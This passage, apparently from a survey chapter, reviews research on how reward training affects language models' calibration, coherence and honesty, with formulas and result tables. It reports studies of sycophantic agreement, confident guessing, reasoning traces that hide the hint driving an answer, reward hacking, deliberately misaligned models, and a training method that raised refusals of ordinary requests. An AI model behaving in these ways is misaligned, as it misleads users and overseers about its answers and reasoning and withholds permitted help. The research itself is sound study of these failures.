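An assistant can also misrepresent the evidence by sounding surer than it should. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same pattern in six newer models. They measured it with the expected calibration error, which sorts N predictions into groups B_m of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

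$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

An error of 0.10 means that confidence is off by ten percentage points on average. The table compares each base model with its post-trained version in the usual chat format, on questions from 57 subjects:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
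|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Post-training made every model more accurate but worsened its calibration and Brier score. Post-training itself caused most of this worsening, and the chat format added a little more.

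The tuning formula suggests one reason. Suppose a base model gives an answer a probability of 0.70 and is right on 70% of such questions. If the reward model scores that answer one point higher than the alternatives but has no more information about whether it is correct, tuning with β = 0.5 raises the probability to 0.95, while the answer is still right only 70% of the time. The tuned probability no longer works as a credence because it reflects which response earns approval as well as how likely the answer is to be true.

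A bias in the reward can make this worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) as finding that reward models often score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that rewards for automatically graded answers also increase overconfidence, so approval isn't the only cause. In experiments with one small model, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) links calibration to training on the probability of text and overconfidence to training on rewards. This is expected because the pretraining loss directly penalises misplaced confidence.

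Asking the models for their confidence as a percentage did not solve the problem. The post-trained models' calibration errors were between 0.41 and 0.71. The base models also did badly, with errors between 0.17 and 0.52, so calibrated token probabilities don't guarantee that a model's stated confidence will be accurate.

Post-trained models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message. The difference averaged 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. So a model can be overconfident in its own answer and still give it up as soon as the user objects.

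### Whether the information survives

A post-trained model might have lost the base model's information about which answers are likely to be correct, or it might retain that information but no longer express it. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, provide evidence for the second possibility. They fitted a linear formula to convert the post-trained model's final internal states into those the base model would have had when reading the same text. They then used the base model's output layer to calculate a confidence score from the converted states. Fitting the formula required no information about which answers were correct.

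On a set of trivia questions, this conversion reduced the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.17 to 0.04. On two harder sets the reductions were proportionally smaller, from 0.45 to 0.25 and from 0.53 to 0.31. When the real base model scored the same answers, the errors were 0.03, 0.25 and 0.30. The conversion therefore achieved nearly all the benefit of using the real base model, and the remaining error mostly reflects that model's poor calibration on hard questions.

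This means that the model still contains much of the information in a form that a simple formula can extract. It doesn't show that the information affects how confident the model sounds. Further training can also improve the model's own calibration, as *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports for models that preference training had made badly calibrated.

### Where approval strengthens the norms

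Raters who can check answers against the evidence have good reason to reward those that follow it. If a rater has a museum's accounts showing entry fees, she can mark down a response that says entry was always free. Training will then make responses that follow the evidence more common, by the same formula that describes how it spreads flattery. This seems to happen often. Reward models favoured correcting the user on most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, and raters in the study by Sharma and colleagues usually preferred a well-explained correction.

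Training on human approval should make a model less honest about evidence when raters can't check the answer, when they share the user's mistake, or when a pleasing response is much easier to recognise than a correct one. The effect should be greatest where the model was already unsure, since a small reward can then change its answer, and where developers optimise strongly for the reward. The same assistant could therefore become more honest about arithmetic, where raters can check its answers, and less honest about its users' business plans.

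Confidence is harder for raters to judge than accuracy. A rater who knows that historians still dispute a date can reward a response that presents it as uncertain. But calibration depends on how often a model is right across many answers, and a rater usually sees one response at a time. If a response gives 90% confidence in an answer that turns out to be correct, the rater can't tell whether 60% would have been better calibrated, and the more confident version will probably read better.

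## Rewarding right answers without checking the reasons

When a computer can check an answer, no person needs to rate it. A program can compare a model's answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run the model's code on a set of tests, and score the attempt 1 or 0. Developers use these scores, called outcome rewards, to train reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace before they answer. Flattery and a confident tone don't raise the score. But the score doesn't depend on the trace, so an invalid argument that reaches the right answer gets the same score as a valid one.

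### One score for every step

Suppose a model has to simplify 16/64. In one attempt it divides both numbers by 16 and gets 1/4. In another it crosses out the 6 in each number and also gets 1/4. In a third it divides incorrectly and gets 1/3. The first two attempts score 1, and the third scores 0.

In a simple version of this training, the program then changes the model's internal numbers θ in proportion to

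$$\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})$$

Here R_i is the score of attempt i, R̄ is the average score over all attempts at problem x, and y_{i,t} is token t of attempt i. The inner sum is the direction of change that makes the attempt's tokens more probable. The average score in the example is 2/3, so every token in a successful attempt gets a weight of 1/3 and every token in the failed one gets −2/3. The update therefore reinforces crossing out the 6s as much as dividing by 16, and it makes any sound steps in the failed attempt less likely.

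This does less harm than it might seem to, because training covers many problems and reinforces the steps that tend to accompany right answers. Crossing out a shared digit also works for 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, but it turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. The trick fails on most fractions, and the same formula then makes it less likely. A step that makes no difference to the answer appears as often in successes as in failures, so on average its frequency doesn't change.

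On long problems, rewarding right answers usually rewards sound reasoning. Suppose a sound step gives the right result 95% of the time and a shortcut gives it 50% of the time, and the final answer is right only if every step is. On a ten-step problem, a model that reasons soundly at every step succeeds 60% of the time, while one that always takes shortcuts succeeds 0.1% of the time. A single shortcut among nine sound steps is harder to remove through training, since those attempts still succeed 32% of the time.

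On a one-step yes-or-no question, guessing is right 50% of the time and sound reasoning 95%. On a question so hard that even careful reasoning is right only 55% of the time, rewarding right answers barely favours reasoning over guessing. Similarly, the models that Qiu and colleagues trained to recommend flights learned less from right answers than from well-reasoned guesses.

### Gains in checking

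Checking makes a model's output longer and improves its score only if it catches mistakes, so outcome rewards should favour checks that work. In the number-game experiments by Gandhi and colleagues, outcome rewards greatly raised Qwen's score. They also strengthened backtracking and verification in Llama after examples had taught it those habits. Base models already do some checking before this training, which the reward can reinforce.

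According to *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), Guo and colleagues (2025) observed that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got better at backtracking and correcting errors during training. Reasoning also helps with simpler tasks, such as counting letters. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. They note that reasoning models count letters correctly.

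Outcome rewards also discourage some contradictions. If a trace has x = 4 on one line and x = 5 on another, at least one is wrong, and the final answer probably is too. A model that notices the conflict and repairs it will score better. Outcome rewards could therefore teach a model to follow a coherence norm, at least while it works on a single problem.

But the formula doesn't compare answers to different problems. If a model gives a 40% chance of rain in one conversation and a 75% chance of no rain in another, a program that scores each conversation separately won't penalise the mismatch. This fits Andrews and Sarkar's finding that GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent when it was given related questions together, though their experiment didn't test the cause.

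### Why guessing pays

Outcome rewards also affect what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students in an exam. If a right answer scores 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a student who is 30% sure of an answer would score 0.3 on average by giving it and 0 by admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, declining to answer is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about which answer is right.

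Nine of the ten widely used language model tests they examined score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, allows partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing made-up details. Their argument concerns tests more than training, but developers choose models and training methods partly by test scores, and a training reward of 1 or 0 creates the same incentive directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) also warns that rewarding only correctness can encourage guessing.

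The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a required confidence t in the question and take off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with "I don't know" still scoring 0. If the model's confidence in its answer is p, its expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero exactly when p is above t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so a model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points for answering and should decline. (The 2025 paper lists this penalty as 2, which is a slip.) The table shows how the best choice changes with t:

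| Required confidence | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

The usual accuracy score can rank a less reliable model higher. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The model o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

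Kalai and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on these questions, stating the scoring rule in each one. The models declined more often as the required confidence rose, but not often enough. With penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

In a simple consistency check, the model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. When the questions didn't mention the scoring, the check led to fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring, a version of the check improved the score for every model at every penalty.

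A model can guess without breaking a coherence norm. It can have coherent credences, give its best answer a probability of 0.3, and still write that answer down because an exam rewards doing so. The fault arises if a user asks how many pills to take and the model guesses without saying so, because the user can't tell how confident the model is, even if its credences are coherent.

Pretraining makes this kind of guess hard to avoid. A base model can learn spelling from recurring patterns in its text, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. A well-calibrated model spreads its probability over many dates, but when it generates text it picks one and states it as fact. Kalai and colleagues show that this happens even if every statement in the training text is true. Under simplifying assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should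 get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline instead, but a score that treats declining as failure discourages this.

### Reasoning towards an answer already chosen

A model may also reach an answer without reasoning, because it has memorised the solution or because the problem contains a clue to it. The steps in its trace then don't affect the score, so the reward doesn't keep them valid. If clues in the training problems usually point to the right answer, training could even favour arguments made up to fit the clues.

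In psychology, motivated reasoning means collecting support for a conclusion one already favours. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for it in three fairly small models: Qwen3 8B, which wrote a reasoning trace by default in this study, and the post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions, which covered general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. Each model answered every question once without a hint, and then once for each option with a hint that the option was correct. The hint was either an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model itself, or a label in the formatting of the question. The researchers always told the models to reason step by step before answering.

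The researchers counted a response as motivated if the model switched from its original answer to the hinted one. Models switched most often when the hint appeared as their own earlier answer, and least often when it was only a label. When analysing internal states, the researchers excluded traces that mentioned the hint, so in the remaining traces the answer appeared to result from the reasoning alone.

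Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained probes on the models' activations from just before the first word of the trace to predict whether the model would switch to the hint. The probes scored between 65% and 82%, depending on the model, questions and type of hint. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random case where the model switched above a random case where it didn't, so guessing would score 50%.

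The researchers also tested when in the trace a probe could identify the hinted option from the model's activations. For Qwen3 on the general-knowledge questions, with the hint presented as an expert's opinion, the probe was 99% accurate at the start of the trace. Its accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing in the middle, then rose to 95% by the end. The hint seems to matter again as the model approaches its answer, although the trace never mentions it.

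These results don't prove that the model had settled on its answer before it started to reason. The hint is part of the question, so it isn't surprising that a probe can detect it at the start. The probes could also identify the hinted option at the end when the model had rejected it, so detecting the hint doesn't show that it determined the answer. The switches may also be predictable because the activations reflect how unsure the model is. Yao and colleagues found that suggestions overturn weakly held answers more easily, so a probe that could detect uncertainty would predict many of the switches without detecting any decision.

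Following the hint can be reasonable. Someone who is unsure about a chemistry question should give weight to an expert's opinion. But if she then writes out an argument from chemistry without mentioning the expert, a reader will wrongly think there are independent grounds for her answer. A reasoning trace that omits the hint is misleading in the same way.

The study didn't compare models before and after training on outcome rewards, so it doesn't show that such training caused the behaviour. Howe and Carroll (2025) found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that training a model towards a goal that conflicts with its later instructions can increase its motivated reasoning.

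### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

If every step adds some risk of error, longer traces could lead to more varied mistakes. Hägele and colleagues tested this by giving models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and separating two kinds of error. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Their main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

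$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

Suppose the right answer to a question is A. A model that always chooses B has no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A second model chooses A 40% of the time and B, C and D 20% of the time each. Its average Brier score is 1.2, of which 0.48 comes from bias and 0.72 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 60%. The second model is right more often, but its wrong answers are unpredictable.

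The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more scattered on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Those questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers then compared each model's attempts at the same question, splitting them at their median reasoning length. The longer attempts had clearly more scattered errors, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

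Telling the models to reason for longer, by contrast, raised accuracy on the science questions and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So extra reasoning doesn't necessarily make answers more random. Unusually long attempts may be those in which the reasoning has gone wrong, while a larger reasoning allowance gives the model more room to find and correct mistakes. Hägele and colleagues suggest that better backtracking explains the improvement, but they couldn't test this properly because the developers haven't published how these allowances work.

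The forum post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers another explanation for the comparison within questions. A short plausible argument may support only one or two of the options, while a longer one could support any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. This seems possible, and the experiment doesn't rule it out. It would still be a problem for the view that norms of reasoning govern these models. Sound arguments from the same facts can't support incompatible answers, so a model that reaches more than one such answer is following arguments that only look sound.

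In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects to the measure's name. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely "incoherent" by this definition, although it would hardly ever be wrong. Replying to the post, one of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. RobertM also argues that the paper overstates its mixed results on larger models, but accepts that the paper could have honestly reported a link between scattered errors and longer tasks.

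The measure differs from probabilistic coherence, since a model that gives the same contradictory answers every time has no variance. But variance does limit how well a model's judgments can fit together across conversations, because if it answers A today and B tomorrow for no reason, no single set of beliefs fits both. Errors from variance are easier to deal with than consistent ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same.

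Like the work on hints, this study measured finished models and didn't compare them with versions trained without outcome rewards. It describes how reasoning models fail, but not how much the reward contributes to those failures.

### Beyond mathematics and code

Mathematics and programming suit outcome rewards because a program can check the answers. This is rarely possible for questions in history or politics, so the case for training on outcome rewards depends partly on whether careful habits learned in mathematics and programming carry over to other subjects. They might, because noticing that two statements conflict is useful in any subject. But a model might learn to check sums without learning to check whether a witness is reliable.

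The evidence for transfer is mixed and mostly indirect. In the study by Hägele and colleagues, models answered science questions more accurately when they reasoned for longer, but many such questions involve calculation, and they all have checkable answers. On the factual questions used by Kalai and colleagues, four leading reasoning models still guessed too readily when wrong answers lost them points.

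Tests of consistency are less encouraging. Potash found that models' estimates of the same probability were no more consistent with each other when the models reasoned for longer. In the coherence ratings that de Langis and colleagues collected, R1-Distill-Llama 8B separated coherent stories from incoherent ones no better than the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B did. R1-Distill-Llama had learned to reason by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had trained on outcome rewards. Imitating those traces evidently didn't help with this task, though training directly on outcome rewards might have.

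The effect of hints in Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment also depended on the subject. The models switched to the hinted answer least often on algebra problems and much more often on common-sense questions. It is hard to write a convincing argument for 15 when the working comes to 12, but much easier to find a reason why someone who wants to read quietly would go to a park rather than a library.

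## Training for consistency directly

A reward for right answers doesn't depend on how confident the model was or whether its answers are consistent with each other. Developers can change the reward to include either.

### Scoring stated confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* has the model state a confidence q, between 0 and 1, after each answer. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

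$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

The subtracted term is a Brier score for a single answer. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 1 gives only 0.20. If the chance is p, stating p gives an average reward of p², which is more than any other stated confidence would give. Because p² increases with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

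This second property depends on the choice of penalty. If the reward scored confidence alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. With a logarithmic penalty, this strategy can still score higher than giving the best answer, even when right answers earn a point. If the best answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model that gives it and states 60% confidence would earn about −0.07 on average, while a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

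The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with this reward and, for comparison, with a reward for right answers only. One experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They sometimes removed one or both paragraphs to give the model good reason to be unsure. The other used maths problems.

| Training task | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other tasks |
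|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 40% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| | Right answers | 63% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| | Right answers and confidence | 62% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Maths | None (base model) | 56% | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| | Right answers | 73% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| | Right answers and confidence | 73% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Adding a score for stated confidence to the reward barely reduced accuracy and removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, since telling the model trained on right answers to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar tasks the new reward roughly halved the error, but stated confidence was still off by more than 20 percentage points on average.

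The reward never compares two answers to the same question, but calibration should still produce some coherence. If only one of several answers can be right, and the model's confidence in each matches its chance of being right, those confidences can't sum to more than 1. The sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar tasks, where the model could be very confident in answers that contradicted each other. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a similar result from Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on the outcomes of forecasts. Its forecasts contradicted one another less, although the training didn't target consistency.

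### Penalising disagreement between answers

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose scoring related answers together. They would maximise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)\big]$$

where the first term is an ordinary training objective and φ is 0 if the answers y₁ and y₂ to the related inputs x₁ and x₂ fit together, and −1 if they don't. The number λ sets how much consistency counts. To reduce sycophancy, for example, x₁ could be a question and x₂ the same question with the user's opinion added, and φ would penalise any difference between the answers.

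The paper is a proposal and reports no training of its own. Pres and colleagues argue that it is easier to judge whether two answers fit together than to produce the right answer. That is often true, but someone still has to specify correctly how the answers should relate. Under one of their rules, if two statements contradict each other, the model's verdicts on them must also contradict each other. Taken literally, this rule would penalise a model for correctly judging both "Paris is in Italy" and "Paris is in Spain" to be false, since the two statements contradict each other.

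The sycophancy rule needs similar care. A model shouldn't change its answer because a user hopes that a museum was always free, but it should consider accounts the user provides that list entry fees. Whoever builds the training pairs therefore has to separate preferences from evidence, which is much of what the model is meant to learn.

Andrews proposes taking the relations from mathematical theorems instead of choosing them one by one. For probabilities, his penalty is the guaranteed profit that Andrews and Sarkar use to measure incoherence. This measure covers every probabilistic contradiction among the answers.

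Andrews extends the idea to preferences with a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose a model has $12 a week to spend on a household's food. One week apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and it buys two apples and five loaves. The next week the prices are reversed, and it buys five apples and two loaves. Each week it spent all $12, though the other week's basket would have cost only $9. Its choices therefore imply that it prefers each basket to the other, which no fixed ranking can explain. Andrews' penalty is the share by which the budgets would have to shrink to remove the conflict, which here is a quarter. Another version checks whether choices under uncertainty fit a single set of probabilities and a single scale of values.

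Andrews did not train a model with these penalties either. He warns that a model could satisfy all of them with terrible beliefs and aims, so they can only supplement other training. He would also apply them within one assigned role at a time, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that different roles should agree. That seems sensible for an assistant that plays characters, but the penalties would then miss many of the contradictions a trained model can produce between conversations.

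Potash describes Scientist AI, from the organisation LawZero, as a prominent proposal for safer AI systems. Its main component, the Predictor, would estimate how probable statements are without pursuing goals. Training would push these estimates towards those given by Bayes' theorem and penalise inconsistent probabilities for the possible explanations of the data. The Predictor could answer a question directly, or it could average its answers over explanations suggested by a second component. In a fully trained system the two results would agree, as the law of total probability requires. Its designers expect direct answers to fall short of this agreement, and use averaging partly to make the system's answers more coherent.

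A penalty on contradictions alone would accept any coherent set of beliefs. According to Potash, LawZero's objective is lowest only at the Bayesian answer. That answer depends on the data, but also on the starting credences. In Potash's own tests, the best current models already came within two percentage points of this kind of coherence without such training. It is therefore unclear how much the new objective would add.

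### Training against a bettor

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained models to avoid losing bets. The paper has one author and has had no outside peer review. He first argues that ordinary pretraining can't fully solve the problem, however good the predictor becomes.

Suppose two authors each write half of the texts on some subject, and one asserts a claim that the other denies. The first wrote 70% of the formal texts and the second wrote 70% of the informal ones. A perfect predictor will give the claim a probability of 0.7 when asked formally and 0.3 when asked informally. A bettor can buy a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true for 0.3, sell an identical one for 0.7, and keep 0.4 whether or not the claim is true.

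Dragonevskiy accepts that the predictor has made no mistake about the text, because style is evidence about who is writing, but a user's style is not evidence about whether the claim is true. A model could therefore learn to predict perfectly the text of people who never contradict themselves and still give incoherent answers as an assistant. Pretraining does not require it to give the same claim the same probability in two contexts.

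His experiments mainly used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small post-trained model. The training penalised credences that would guarantee a bettor a profit, either from bets on a claim and its negation or from bets on the same claim asked in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format. The model also continued to train on claims whose truth was known. On new statements, the median profit from negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003 per unit staked, but two of the four runs then did no better than chance on simple chains of inference. Some of the failures had moved every credence to about 0.5, while others had extreme credences that agreed with one another but not with the facts.

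He then added a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known, to anchor the credences. The table shows the average results over ten runs for each kind of training.

| Guaranteed profit | Before training | Facts only | Facts and anchor | Facts, anchor and betting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Same claim in two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

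With both penalties, accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83% for training on facts alone, and eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability. The anchor alone helped with negations, probably because a model that learns that a claim is true and its negation false also learns that the two probabilities should sum to 1. Only the betting penalty helped across formats.

The method was less reliable with a model of seven billion parameters. In one run in four, the model's accuracy on factual questions fell to about chance. Weakening the betting penalty or strengthening the anchor prevented this in four small follow-up runs. Even before training, this larger model showed very little incoherence in many of the tests, but nearly all its credences were close to 0 or 1. A model with such extreme credences can pass many consistency checks without having learned to weigh uncertainty.

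### Drawing out what a model already represents

Consistency training may also help a model express something it has learned but can't report. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this with 100 imaginary coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to produce realistic sequences of flips for every coin, and to state the chance of heads for half of them. The model could imitate flips of the other coins but couldn't state their chance of heads.

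They then rewarded the model for stating a chance that predicted its own flips on 40 of the remaining coins, without ever giving it the true figures. On ten coins left out of this training, its statements matched its flips about as well (R² = 0.64) as those of a model taught the true figures for the 40 coins (R² = 0.62). This is good evidence that the model already contained the information, and that comparing its answers with its behaviour was enough to bring it out.

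The same method works with rules in ordinary language. Before training, the model's descriptions of when it refuses requests predicted its behaviour poorly. When another model used them to write requests that should be refused, the first model refused only 36%. After the researchers trained the descriptions to fit the behaviour, the refusal rate rose to 92%. Training the behaviour to fit the descriptions instead cut the success rate of a standard set of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but it also raised refusals of ordinary requests from 1% to 10%.

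A model can most easily describe itself accurately by being vague. Without constraints, models often settled on the rule "be safe", which fits almost any behaviour and so can't be used to predict what a model will do. The researchers had to demand specific rules, reward engagement with requests and limit how far the model drifted from its earlier behaviour. They also needed both requests that each rule said to refuse and requests that it said to answer. Their method struggled with a model that rarely refused anything, because the data contained too few refusals to check its descriptions against.

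*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) used consistency to replace human labels. Its method searches for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another and that don't conflict logically, then trains the model on them. On tasks such as judging whether maths solutions are correct, this worked about as well as training on correct labels. The method depends on the model already having a clear concept that fits the task. It can't discover, for example, that a developer prefers poems that mention the sun. It also works poorly with long inputs, because the model has to read many examples together.

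### Consistently wrong

All of these methods can strengthen a model's faults if those faults are consistent. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, using 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. For example, they trained models on conversations in which a user proposes a correct answer to an arithmetic problem and the model confirms it. The models became sycophantic and confirmed wrong answers too.

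One study applied seven kinds of consistency training. Some methods had a model choose among or revise its own answers and then learn from the result, while others trained it to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue. The training usually reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and two methods did so in 80% of runs. But all seven increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it.

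Africa and Mani show how choosing among a model's answers can make sycophancy more or less common. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are sycophantic, and it draws three and keeps the one in which it is most confident. If it is always more confident in sycophantic answers, it will keep one whenever at least one of the three is sycophantic, which happens 78% of the time. If it is always less confident in them, it will keep one only when all three are sycophantic, which happens 6% of the time.

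This explained only part of their results. Training the models on their own new answers, without any selection, accounted for much of the reduction in the less stable faults. Selection and revision contributed more to the growth of sycophancy. In any case, a model that always agrees with users is following a stable policy, and a method that rewards stability does not discourage it.

Training for coherence therefore has to rely on something else as well. *Beyond Binary Rewards* and Dragonevskiy use known answers, which limits their methods to questions that somebody can settle. The method of Wen and colleagues uses what the model learned in pretraining, so it can work without known answers. But a misconception that is common in human text may be as easy to predict from related claims as a fact is, and on such questions the method could make the model more consistent in its error.

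### Relations and pressures absent from training

A model that scores well after consistency training may have acquired a general norm, or it may have learned only the relations that the training checked. Tests on relations that the training left out could distinguish these possibilities, but the existing results are mixed.

Dragonevskiy never trained his models on transitivity, the rule that if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C, but in all ten runs with the anchor they became more coherent about it than the original model. In his first experiment, however, coherence about "A and B" did not improve. He also trained a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, on negations worded "it is not the case that" and tested it on the Russian for "it is false that". The guaranteed profit was 0.005, far below the comparison model's 0.126 but hundreds of times higher than on the wording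 used in training. So the model seems to have learned something more general than the phrase, along with some habits specific to it.

A model can more easily stay consistent on new questions than under pressure to be inconsistent. In *Self-CTRL*, the gains carried over to kinds of requests left out of training, but Pres and colleagues did not test requests designed to make the model break its stated rules. Dragonevskiy's tests also involve no user who wants a contradiction. A model could give matching probabilities in every format and still endorse both of a museum's incompatible histories if the user insisted.

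A stricter experiment would train a model only on negations and changes of format, then test it on conditional probabilities, combinations of claims and new evidence. In some tests a user would press the model to accept a contradiction, and in others the user would present good evidence against its first answer. If the model passed, it would be reasonable to say that the norm governs it, at least in part. If it succeeded only with negations and formats, it would have learned only the kinds of consistency it was trained on.
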